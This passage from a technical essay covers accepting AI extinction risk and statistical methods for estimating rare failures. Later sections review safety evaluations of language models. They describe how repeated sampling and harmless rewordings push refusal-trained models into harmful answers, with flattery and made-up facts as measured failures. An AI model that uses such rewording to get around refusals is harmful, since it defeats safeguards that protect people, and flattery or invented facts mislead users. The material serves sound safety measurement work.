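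Jones instead adjusts the utility function so that a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption at every $\gamma$. The last column of the table applies this to Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates. Raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 2 then cuts the acceptable risk by a factor of about 7.5, compared with about 39,000 in their own calibration. Their 0.28%, which they present as the result for realistic risk aversion, therefore depends heavily on a value of life that is hard to defend. Their comparison of these limits with the 10–25% chance of catastrophe that some heads of AI companies have mentioned is better supported. The corrected limit of 7.8% at $\gamma=2$ is still below that range, although the 16% at $\gamma=1.5$ falls inside it.

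Other assumptions also change the limits. If AI also halves ordinary mortality, Jones's limit at $\gamma=2$ rises from 4.9% to 29%, because the ceiling on utility from consumption does not limit the value of extra years of life. The effect of a lower discount rate depends on $\gamma$. When Growiec and Prettner lower the rate from 3% to 0.2%, the acceptable risk at $\gamma=1$ rises from 45% to 88%, because later growth counts for more. At $\gamma=1.5$ it falls from 0.28% to 0.08%, because the planner gives more weight to a distant future in which utility from consumption would be close to its ceiling anyway.

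A planner who would accept a high risk of extinction can still be willing to give up a lot to avoid it. With $\gamma=1$, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept a 45% chance of extinction if that were the only way to get 30% growth, but would also give up 87.5% of consumption in every future year to remove a 10% chance. At 30% growth, giving up that much delays reaching each level of consumption by about seven years.

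Growiec and Prettner urge caution about a function that uses one number to represent several attitudes. In their model, $\gamma$ governs both how people spread consumption over time and how much extinction risk humanity accepts, but nobody has shown that these go together. Growiec and Prettner also note that a few political leaders and company heads may make the actual decision, and may be far less averse to the risk than the public.

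Both models in effect use $b=1$, since they value extinction as the sum of individual deaths and the years that would have followed. If extinction counted ten times as much, Jones's limit at $\gamma=2$ would fall from 4.9% to about 0.5%. A power weight with $b=1.1$ is enough to produce that factor of ten because extinction would mean 8 billion deaths.

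## Statistical methods for estimating rare events

The 1 in 20,000 probability of System B's accident was an assumption. For a real system, the probability has to be estimated, and the obvious way is to run the system many times and count the accidents.

### Counting failures

If each of $n$ independent trials fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures at all is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

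$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which statisticians call the rule of three. It is an upper 95% confidence bound: if the true rate were above $3/n$, a clean run of $n$ trials would have had less than a 5% chance. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication and might otherwise report a risk of zero.

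Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the number of trials needed rises to about 4.7 million. Even a system with a true failure rate of one in 10 million, a tenth of the limit, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in three million trials.

The upper bound from the rule of three is often far from anyone's best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and the new one caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate. A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the unknown rate before seeing the data. With a prior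 centred on the old agent's rate, the 95% upper bound falls to 0.11% and the average estimate to 0.022%.

When no failures have been observed, the estimated failure rate depends in large part on the prior, even if the prior is meant to be "neutral". Statisticians use several neutral priors, and after 167 trials without a failure, these give upper bounds on the failure rate that range from 1.8% down to almost zero.

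A cautious upper bound on one rate can also make a later calculation understate the risk. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn girl who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. The rule of three put the false-positive rate at no more than 0.023%, and using that rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Using their average estimate of the rate, about 0.007%, gave her a 5.3% chance. Because the cautious bound understated her risk by a factor of three, they recommend reporting the whole distribution instead of one upper bound. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out a different problem, that multiplying several such bounds together compounds their pessimism.

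### Why testing cannot certify ultra-reliable software

Engineers ran into the limits of counting failures decades ago with aircraft software. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that this is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But verifying that rate with the rule of three would require three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

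*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) works through a similar case, in which the probability of failure is $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour flight. The expected time to the first failure is 1.14 million years when testing one copy of the system and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies at once. A good estimate would require more than one failure.

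Testing faster than real time helps when a system receives inputs infrequently. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input per hour would need about 32 years of testing to meet the same target, and one that receives an input per day would need 1.3 years. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs per second, so it would still need over a million years.

Another idea is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalyse, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after one fix to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would be enough, but the last bug would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

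Littlewood and Strigini reach the same limit by a Bayesian route. Suppose an observer begins with no opinion about the failure rate and then watches the software run for $t_0$ hours without failing. The probability that it runs for another $t$ hours is

$$P(\text{no failure for } t \text{ more hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 99% chance of surviving the next ten hours but only a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000. A 50% chance of surviving a billion hours would require a billion failure-free hours first. An observer can reach that confidence with less testing only by starting with a strong belief that the software is reliable, and the test then contributes little to the conclusion. A good record on earlier projects is also weak evidence. For an observer who starts with no opinion, ten successes in ten projects leave a one-in-twelve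 chance that the next project falls short.

Twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, thought that the basic message still held, although cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible. The doubt was now whether the test equipment was trustworthy and whether the check on each answer could detect errors. They also rejected the fixed limits that other writers had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The lowest failure rate that testing can demonstrate depends on the system, the confidence required and the money available.

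These calculations also assume that the test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use. Three million failure-free trials on easy inputs do not bound the failure rate on hard ones.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Counting failures ignores how close the system came to failing in the other trials. If outcomes are graded by severity, extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, can use the moderately bad ones to estimate how likely the very bad ones are.

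Its main tool is the generalised Pareto distribution. The analyst picks a high threshold $u$, keeps only the observations above it, and fits a curve to the amounts $y$ by which they exceed it:

$$P(X > u + y) = \zeta_u \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi} .$$

Here $\zeta_u$ is the share of all observations above the threshold. The scale $\sigma$ sets the typical size of an excess, in the same units as the harm. The shape $\xi$ determines how heavy the tail is. The tail is exponential at $\xi=0$ and Pareto-like with index $1/\xi$ when $\xi$ is positive. A negative $\xi$ implies a maximum harm at $\sigma/|\xi|$ above the threshold.

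A theorem justifies using one family for so many problems. Under mild conditions, the excesses over a threshold come closer to this form as the threshold rises, whatever the distribution below it looks like. To estimate the severity that outcomes exceed with some small probability $p$, the analyst solves the formula for $y$, as Murphy, Tawn and Varty (2023) do in *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*:

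$$y_p = \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\zeta_u}{p}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right],$$

or $\sigma \ln(\zeta_u/p)$ when $\xi=0$. The table applies this to a threshold that 1% of observations exceed. Every entry is a distance above the threshold in units of $\sigma$.

| Shape $\xi$ | Quantile, 1 in 10,000 | Quantile, 1 in a million | CVaR, worst millionth |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
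| 0 | 4.6 | 9.2 | 10.2 |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 26.5 | 34.4 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 198 | 398 |

The quantile estimates from the highest and lowest shape parameters differ by a factor of 6 at the one-in-10,000 level and 47 at the one-in-a-million level. The CVaR estimates at the one-in-a-million level differ by a factor of 92. At a shape of 1, the one-in-a-million quantile is 9,999 units above the threshold and CVaR is infinite.

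### How well can anyone know the shape?

*Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) gives the standard error of the usual estimate of the shape $\xi$ as about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n_u}$ in large samples, where $n_u$ is the number of observations above the threshold. Suppose an analyst has 10,000 observations, 100 of them above the threshold, and estimates a shape of 0.2. The standard error is 0.12, so a 95% interval for the shape runs from about −0.04 to 0.44. With the scale held fixed, the one-in-a-million severity could be from 8 to 124 units above the threshold. A sample that gives a higher shape tends to give a lower scale, which narrows this range but leaves most of it.

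More data narrow the range slowly. With 10,000 observations above the threshold, it shrinks to between 23 and 31 units. If those are still the top 1%, the whole sample has a million observations, so estimating a one-in-a-million event requires little extrapolation. Belzile and Davison also warn that the estimates can be badly biased in small samples, where the normal approximation behind such intervals may be poor.

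Lowering the threshold gives the analyst more observations to fit, but the theorem only applies far out in the tail, so a low threshold lets ordinary outcomes determine the estimated shape of the tail. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures for making this trade-off. They reject simple rules such as always taking the top 1% of observations, because the share above the threshold should shrink as the sample grows.

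If the generalised Pareto distribution fits, raising the threshold should leave its shape parameter unchanged. Analysts check this by plotting the estimated shape against the threshold and looking for the point where it levels off, but sometimes it never does. The standard troublesome example is a set of 154 measurements of the River Nidd in England. Murphy and colleagues report a shape of about 0.5 at low thresholds, which implies floods with no upper limit and infinite variance, and −0.5 at high ones, which implies that floods can never exceed the threshold by more than twice the scale parameter.

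Data on social disasters can behave similarly. Nordhaus estimated a tail index of 4.2 for all the economic disasters he examined and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%, which correspond to shape parameters of 0.24 and 0.42. A one-in-a-million event lies 33 scale units above a 1% threshold with the first shape and 109 with the second, although his estimate for the larger falls has a wide margin of error.

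Murphy and colleagues automate the choice of threshold. For each candidate threshold, their method resamples the data many times, fits the distribution to each resample and measures the average gap between the fitted quantiles and the resampled ones. It then picks the threshold with the smallest average gap. They also find that confidence intervals are much too narrow when analysts treat the chosen threshold as known. They correct this by repeating the whole procedure, including the choice of threshold, on further resamples, which brings the coverage of the intervals close to the stated level.

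Extended versions of the generalised Pareto distribution add parameters that make the results less sensitive to the threshold. *Extended Generalised Pareto Models for Tail Estimation* (2011) uses them because two plausible thresholds can give significantly different estimates of the same extreme.

None of these refinements helps if the worst events have a different cause from the moderate ones. Records of ordinary software faults, for instance, may have no bearing on deliberate sabotage. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) makes the same criticism of a forecast for AI systems that extends a straight line through the highest risk scores. The forecast is too low when the evaluation data lack a rare, dangerous kind of input.

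### Importance sampling

An analyst who can control what the system encounters doesn't have to wait for rare events. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, called the proposal, under which failures are common, and then corrects for having done so. Let $f$ be the original distribution, $g$ the proposal and $F$ the set of failures. Each draw $x_i$ from $g$ that is a failure counts for its weight $f(x_i)/g(x_i)$ instead of counting as 1:

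$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}[x_i \in F] .$$

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is the true probability. To see why, write out the average of one term under $g$:

$$\int_F g(x)\,\frac{f(x)}{g(x)}\,dx = \int_F f(x)\,dx = p .$$

The proposal $g$ cancels as long as it gives some probability to every failure that $f$ can produce, since a failure with zero probability under $g$ cannot enter the sum.

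Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of draws needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. A standard normal variable exceeds 4.75 about once in a million draws, and estimating that probability directly with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about 100 million draws. If the analyst instead draws from a normal distribution centred on 4.75, about half the draws exceed 4.75. Each of these gets a weight of at most about 1 in 80,000 to correct for the change in distribution, and 540 draws give the same accuracy.

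The variance of a single term is

$$\int_F \frac{f(x)^2}{g(x)}\,dx - p^2 ,$$

which becomes very large if $g$ is tiny somewhere in the failure region where $f$ is not. In the normal example, narrowing the proposal's standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 makes the variance infinite, because the proposal then thins out much faster than the original distribution. The estimate is still unbiased, but this is little comfort to someone who runs it once.

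A single run can be misleading when the analyst overlooks one cause of failure. Suppose failures have a total probability of one in a million, half from cause A and half from cause B. The analyst knows only about A and builds a proposal distribution that produces A in half of all draws but B only once in 100,000. A run of 1,000 draws has a 99% chance of containing no B. The analyst will then report about 0.5 in a million, half the true value, with an apparent standard error of only 3%. In the other 1% of runs, one occurrence of B carries a weight of 0.05 and raises the estimate to about 50 times the true value. The average estimate over all possible runs is exactly one in a million.

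Mixing some of the original distribution $f$ into the proposal limits how large the weights can get. If 10% of draws come from $f$, no weight can exceed 10, so the method needs at most about ten times as many draws as direct sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses a related mixture when it samples from deliberately unsafe versions of language models. The mixture keeps the variance finite, but 1,000 draws from it would not have included cause B. Finding that cause depends on the analyst's knowledge of how the system can fail.

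The best possible proposal is the original distribution restricted to failures. Every weight would then equal $p$, and one draw would give the exact answer. But calculating the weights would require knowing $p$, the quantity the analyst wants to estimate, so in practice analysts look for a proposal reasonably close to the best one.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation needs no proposal designed in advance. It approaches the rare event through a series of less rare ones. Let $F_1$ contain all outcomes above a moderate severity, $F_2$ those above a higher severity, and so on up to the target event $F_m$. Since each set lies inside the one before,

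$$P(F_m) = P(F_1)\prod_{j=2}^{m} P(F_j \mid F_{j-1}) .$$

If an event requires six steps in sequence, each with a 10% probability given the steps before it, the event's probability is one in a million. A modest sample is enough to estimate each conditional probability, but not to estimate the final probability directly.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, describe the procedure, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001. With 1,000 draws per stage, it runs as follows:

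1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the original distribution and score the severity of each result.
2. Keep the worst 100. The mildest of these sets the first severity level.
3. Starting from each of the 100, make small random changes to the input. Accept a change only if the result stays above the current level, and otherwise keep the previous input. Continue until there are 1,000 inputs again.
4. Repeat with the worst 100 of the new set, until the next level would reach the target severity.
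5. Multiply the 10% from each completed stage by the share of the last set that reaches the target.

The random changes follow a rule that preserves the original distribution of the inputs, conditional on being above the current level, so the product estimates the right probability. For a one-in-a-million event, the procedure needs about 5,500 evaluations. If the draws within a stage were independent, the standard error would be about 23% of the answer, and direct sampling would need about 18.5 million draws to match it. In practice, the draws resemble the ones they started from, so the error is larger.

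The probabilities in the product must be conditional. Littlewood and Strigini discuss an old engineering shortcut that ignores this. Several teams write separate versions of a program so that a fault in one will not affect the others. If failures were independent, three versions that each fail once in 1,000 inputs would all fail together once in a billion. Experiments found much smaller gains, partly because an input that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the rest.

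Subset simulation also depends on a severity score that rises as inputs get closer to causing a catastrophe. If a catastrophic input looks harmless until a small change completes it, the early stages don't favour similar inputs, and the procedure may never find it. If failures are all-or-nothing, there are no intermediate levels to use. The weakness is much the same as with cause B in the previous example. Both methods make up for scarce data by assuming where failures lie, and a single run may not reveal that the assumption is wrong.

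### Why CVaR is harder to check than a quantile

A quantile estimate is simple to check against what happens. If a company claims that harm will exceed some level in only 1% of periods, harm should exceed that level in about ten of 1,000 periods, give or take three. The size of each excess doesn't affect the check.

Checking CVaR requires knowing how large the excesses are, and few observations bear on that. System B has a 0.005% chance of 1,000 units of harm and a CVaR of 50 at the 99.9% level. After 10,000 periods, the natural estimate is the average of the worst ten. There is a 61% chance that no accident has occurred and the estimate is zero. A single accident makes it 100, so no possible estimate is close to the true value of 50. If the tail is generalised Pareto with a shape parameter of 0.5 or more, the variance of the excesses is infinite and the ordinary standard error of their average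 is not meaningful.

CVaR has another problem, which remains even with unlimited data. Statisticians like to compare forecasters with a scoring rule, which assigns a penalty based on the forecast and the outcome. A statistic is elicitable if some scoring rule gives the lowest average penalty to the forecaster who reports its true value. The squared error does this for the mean. For a quantile at level $\alpha$, one such rule is

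$$S(q,x) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(x-q) & \text{if } x > q,\\ (1-\alpha)\,(q-x) & \text{if } x \le q. \end{cases}$$

At the 99% level, the pinball loss penalizes each unit of underestimation 99 times as heavily as a unit of overestimation, and the average penalty is lowest when the estimate equals the 99% quantile. Tilmann Gneiting showed in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011) that no such scoring rule exists for conditional value at risk (CVaR).

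Systems A and B show why no scoring rule for CVaR can exist. Both have a CVaR of 10 at the 99.5% level, so under such a rule a forecast of 10 would get the lowest average penalty for each. If a coin toss decides which system is in use, the average penalty for any forecast is halfway between its penalties for A and B, so 10 would still be the best forecast. But the combined system causes 1,000 units of harm with probability 0.0025% and 10 units with probability 0.5%, which gives a CVaR of 14.95. The rule would therefore give the lowest penalty to the wrong forecast.

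CVaR has no scoring rule of its own, but Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel proved in *Higher Order Elicitability and Osband's Principle* (2016) that VaR and CVaR are elicitable as a pair, so a scoring rule can rank forecasters who report both. This works because the same minimisation gives both values. Likewise, the variance has no scoring rule of its own but has one jointly with the mean.

Gneiting's result rules out ranking forecasters on CVaR alone with a single score, so a regulator who wants to use CVaR should ask for the quantile as well. One can still test a CVaR forecast by comparing it with the average of the losses beyond VaR. For very rare events, the scarcity of data is a more serious obstacle, which no scoring rule removes.

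### Errors in the calculation itself

Each method above gives a probability on the condition that its assumptions hold. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small probabilities this condition can matter more than the calculation. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at $r$. If its argument has a probability $e$ of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a probability $c$ in that case, the overall probability is

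$$(1-e)\,r + e\,c .$$

The report supplies only $r$. Take $r$ to be one in a billion, and $e$ and $c$ to be 1 in 1,000 each. The total is

$$10^{-9}\times 0.999 + 10^{-3}\times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001\times 10^{-6},$$

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of the risk now comes from the possibility of error. A better calculation on the same assumptions would barely help: reducing the reported figure from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-40}$ lowers the total by only 0.1%. The second number is not a caricature. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, below $10^{-40}$ in spoken remarks.

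Evidence from other fields suggests that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in a risk analysis is plausible. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this range as a lower bound because many flawed papers are never retracted. In hospitals, about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a dose error, even though such errors can be fatal. Fields differ, and risk analysts have more time to check their arithmetic than nurses do, but it is hard to see why analysts would be a million times more reliable.

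An argument can fail in its background theory, in its model of the particular case, or in its calculations. Ord and colleagues suggest estimating the chance that each part is adequate and multiplying the three. If the theory and the calculations each have a 99.9% chance of being right and the model has a 99% chance, the argument has a 1.2% chance of being flawed. In a generalised Pareto estimate, setting the threshold too low or leaving out a kind of disaster would be a flaw in the model.

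An error in estimating an ordinary probability could just as well mean that the true risk is lower, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. No argument is ever certain, but Ord and colleagues argue that adding a second, independent argument helps because both are less likely to be wrong than one alone. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the total risk in the example falls to about two in a billion. But two groups of experts may share a mistake, just as separately written programs do. If the second argument has a 10% chance of being flawed whenever the first is, the total risk is about one in 10 million.

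The weakest part of the calculation is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which is usually a guess. If that probability were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be about two in a billion, close to the report's original estimate. The argument therefore shows that the report's calculation cannot, on its own, justify a figure as low as one in a billion, but it does not show that the risk is one in a million.

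How much this matters depends on the quantile level. The flaw in the example adds about one in a million to any small estimate. It barely changes an estimate of 1%, doubles an estimate of one in a million, and multiplies an estimate of one in a billion by a thousand.

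## Experiments that repeat one request many times

An evaluator who sends a model one dangerous request and gets a refusal learns little about rare failures. The table gives the chance of at least one failure when the evaluator repeats the request, for three elicitation probabilities.

| Chance of failure per answer | At least one in 1 answer | At least one in 100 | At least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
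| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |

Sampling $k$ answers to a request mostly reveals failures more common than 1 in $k$, so the number of answers implicitly sets a quantile level. For example, checking whether any of 10,000 answers is harmful is roughly the same as checking whether the 99.99% quantile of the model's answers is harmful.

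### Five models and 313 harmful requests

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Rico Angell and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice. They gave 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark to five open models trained to refuse such requests. The requests contained no tricks to get around the refusals.

Each model first gave one deterministic answer, always choosing the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). It then gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to the same request. Another language model, called a judge, labeled which answers were harmful.

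| Model | Requests with a harmful deterministic answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on both measures, went from one request to 56.

The two columns differ in sampling method as well as in the number of answers. A model can have a 40% chance of answering a request harmfully and still refuse when it always picks the most likely token, so part of the increase comes from switching to random sampling. Repetition clearly matters too, because the number of requests with a harmful answer kept rising as Angell and colleagues took more samples. In a separate test on 100 of the requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 samples for only 11% of them.

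The number of samples also changed which model looked safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it had given harmful answers to more. This can happen if, for example, a hypothetical model C fails once in 100 answers on 10% of requests, a hypothetical model D fails once in 10,000 answers on 50% of requests, and neither fails on the rest.

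| Measure | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate per answer | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| Requests with a failure in 100 answers | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Requests with a failure in 10,000 answers | 10% | 32% |

C fails 20 times as often as D, but D looks three times worse at 10,000 answers per request. The ranking reverses at about 2,200 answers per request.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Comparison requires valid measurement* when they varied how randomly two Llama 2 models chose their words. The average success rate of a single answer stayed near 20% except at the most random settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers still rose, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Many other requests became less likely to succeed.

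### Estimating the rate with fewer samples

Taking 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests requires 3.13 million answers per model, and looking for one-in-a-million failures in the same way would require 100 times as many. Wu and Hilton (2024) posed the problem of doing this with less computation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, following earlier work on image classifiers.

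The experiments used random inputs and deterministic models. Each input was a string of tokens drawn independently from a fixed distribution, such as the tokens of Python code or Spanish text. A model "failed" when it chose one particular next token, a harmless stand-in for a real failure. The researchers used eight input distributions and three small models, and picked target tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then allowed each estimator only about 65,000.

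Two of the four estimators used importance sampling, which looks for inputs that favour the target token and then reweights the results. One adjusted the probability of each input token separately. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could find combinations of tokens that matter only together.

The other two methods extrapolated from the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs. The simpler one fitted a normal curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The second split the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and treated them as independent. It then paired every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 real samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

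Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ with the loss

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1,$$

which is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The table gives the average loss over the eight input distributions.

| Estimator | 1-layer model | 2-layer model | 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
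| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation, normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Extrapolation, recombined parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The first row stands in for direct sampling, which would almost always have found nothing. Importance sampling did best at every model size, but it was far from precise. An estimator would get a loss of 1.48 if every estimate were about 11 times too high. Wu and Hilton had already adjusted each method's outputs using the known probabilities of other tokens before measuring the loss.

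The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the researchers did this work, is nevertheless more interested in extrapolation, because importance sampling does not work if nobody can find an input that triggers the failure. For example, suppose a model computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but that code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

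Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the opposite case, in which the request is fixed and the answer is random. They sampled answers from a less safe variant of the model and reweighted them to match the original model. Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They report that 500 samples from the variant are enough to estimate a failure rate of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 direct samples would have a 5% chance of including any failures.

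The method also worked on innocent but leading questions, where the failures were flattery and made-up facts. It was at least as accurate as direct sampling on these questions, and it helped most with flattery, the rarer failure.

The evidence for this accuracy is weaker at the lowest rates, because the direct estimates used as the benchmark are noisy there. If 10,000 direct samples contain one failure, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The main comparison excluded requests with no failures in 10,000 samples. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed commercial model.

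### Extrapolating from a less safe model

In May 2026, Pernice and Aranguri reported a larger saving in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (a rollout is one complete sampled answer). Like Angell and colleagues, they used a less safe variant of the model, but they also sampled from a series of models between that variant and the original.

The researchers measured how often each intermediate model complied with a harmful request and plotted the logarithm of that rate against the model's position in the series. Where the rate was below 50%, the points fell roughly on a straight line, which the researchers extended to the original model.

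Suppose the compliance rate is 30% halfway along the series, 3% at 65% of the way and 0.3% at 80%. The rate falls tenfold with every 15 percentage points, so extending the line gives a rate of about 1 in 7,200 for the original model. But if the rate falls twice as fast over the last 20 points, the true figure is about 1 in 155,000. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is only an empirical pattern and may fail elsewhere. They tested it on one model, Qwen 3 4B, which has 4 billion parameters.

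The "30 times" figure is also for a narrower task than the title suggests. From 200 harmful requests, Pernice and Aranguri kept those that the model had refused 100 times out of 100. They then tested how well each method separated the requests that the model complied with at least once in 100,000 answers from those it never complied with. Their method matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers.

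A method can sort requests well in this way even if all its estimates are ten times too high. The group labels are also noisy, because a request with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 37% chance of being put in the "never" group.

The method also beat importance sampling, but Pernice and Aranguri drew those samples directly from the less safe variant. Angell and colleagues first tuned their variant to stay closer to the original model, which reduces the error. The method's saving of up to 30 times is therefore not directly comparable with Angell and colleagues' saving of 10 to 20 times.

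### Harmless rewording

Each of these estimates applies to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the refusals. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the most effective rewording raised it from about 1 in 8 million to 28% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 1 in 5,000 to 45% on Qwen2.5-7B.

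The size of the largest shifts is doubtful because some of the starting estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, too low to check by direct sampling. The rewordings were also not all equivalent to the originals, since one printed example, about a refund, drops the original's stated aim of tricking the shop.

However, Angell and colleagues confirmed the general pattern with a direct check. For each of 100 requests, they took 100 answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the rewording for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Rewording a request can therefore reveal as much as repeating it thousands of times, and a low rate of harmful answers to one wording is poor evidence that the model will refuse another.

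### When the judge makes mistakes

Nobody can read 3.13 million answers, so the results depend on the judge. A judge can miss a harmful answer or flag a harmless one. If the true failure rate is $q$, Chouldechova and colleagues give the rate that the evaluator will measure on average as

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot q + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-q),$$

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. When $q$ is tiny, almost every answer is harmless, and even a very low FPR can swamp the real failures. The table assumes that the judge catches 90% of harmful answers.

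| False-positive rate | Measured rate if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of flagging a request that never fails, in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 in 10,000 | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.0 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.9 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.9 in 10,000 | over 99.9% |

A judge that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers would make a perfectly safe model appear to fail on practically every request. A false-positive rate of 1 in 7,400 would be enough to flag 74.0% of requests, the figure for Llama-3.1-8B, even if none of the model's answers were harmful. For Olmo-3-7B, the judge flagged only 17.9% of requests, so its false-positive rate on that model cannot be much above 1 in 50,000 if the rate is the same for every request. The rate may well differ between models, in which case the judge could also distort their ranking.

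*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 answers that the same judge had flagged as harmful, and human readers found only 1,437 of them harmful, or 22% (the paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round). Most of these answers came from deliberate attacks, which can produce garbled text that confuses a judge, so the figure may not carry over to plain requests. But the readers applied a loose standard, counting an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked.

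If 22% did apply, a request with one flagged answer would have a 22% chance of having produced a truly harmful answer. If the judge's mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one truly harmful answer would rise to about 71% with five flagged answers and 92% with ten. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers per request. It also finds that adding more judges is not a reliable fix, because judges often agree on the wrong verdict.

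*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends correcting the measured rate by solving the formula above for $q$. When the true rate is low, this correction requires a very accurate estimate of the FPR. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the relative error from false positives as roughly the FPR divided by the true rate, so if both are 1 in 10,000, the error is about as large as the rate being measured. By the rule of three, showing that the FPR is below even that level would require people to check 30,000 harmless answers and find that the judge had flagged none of them.

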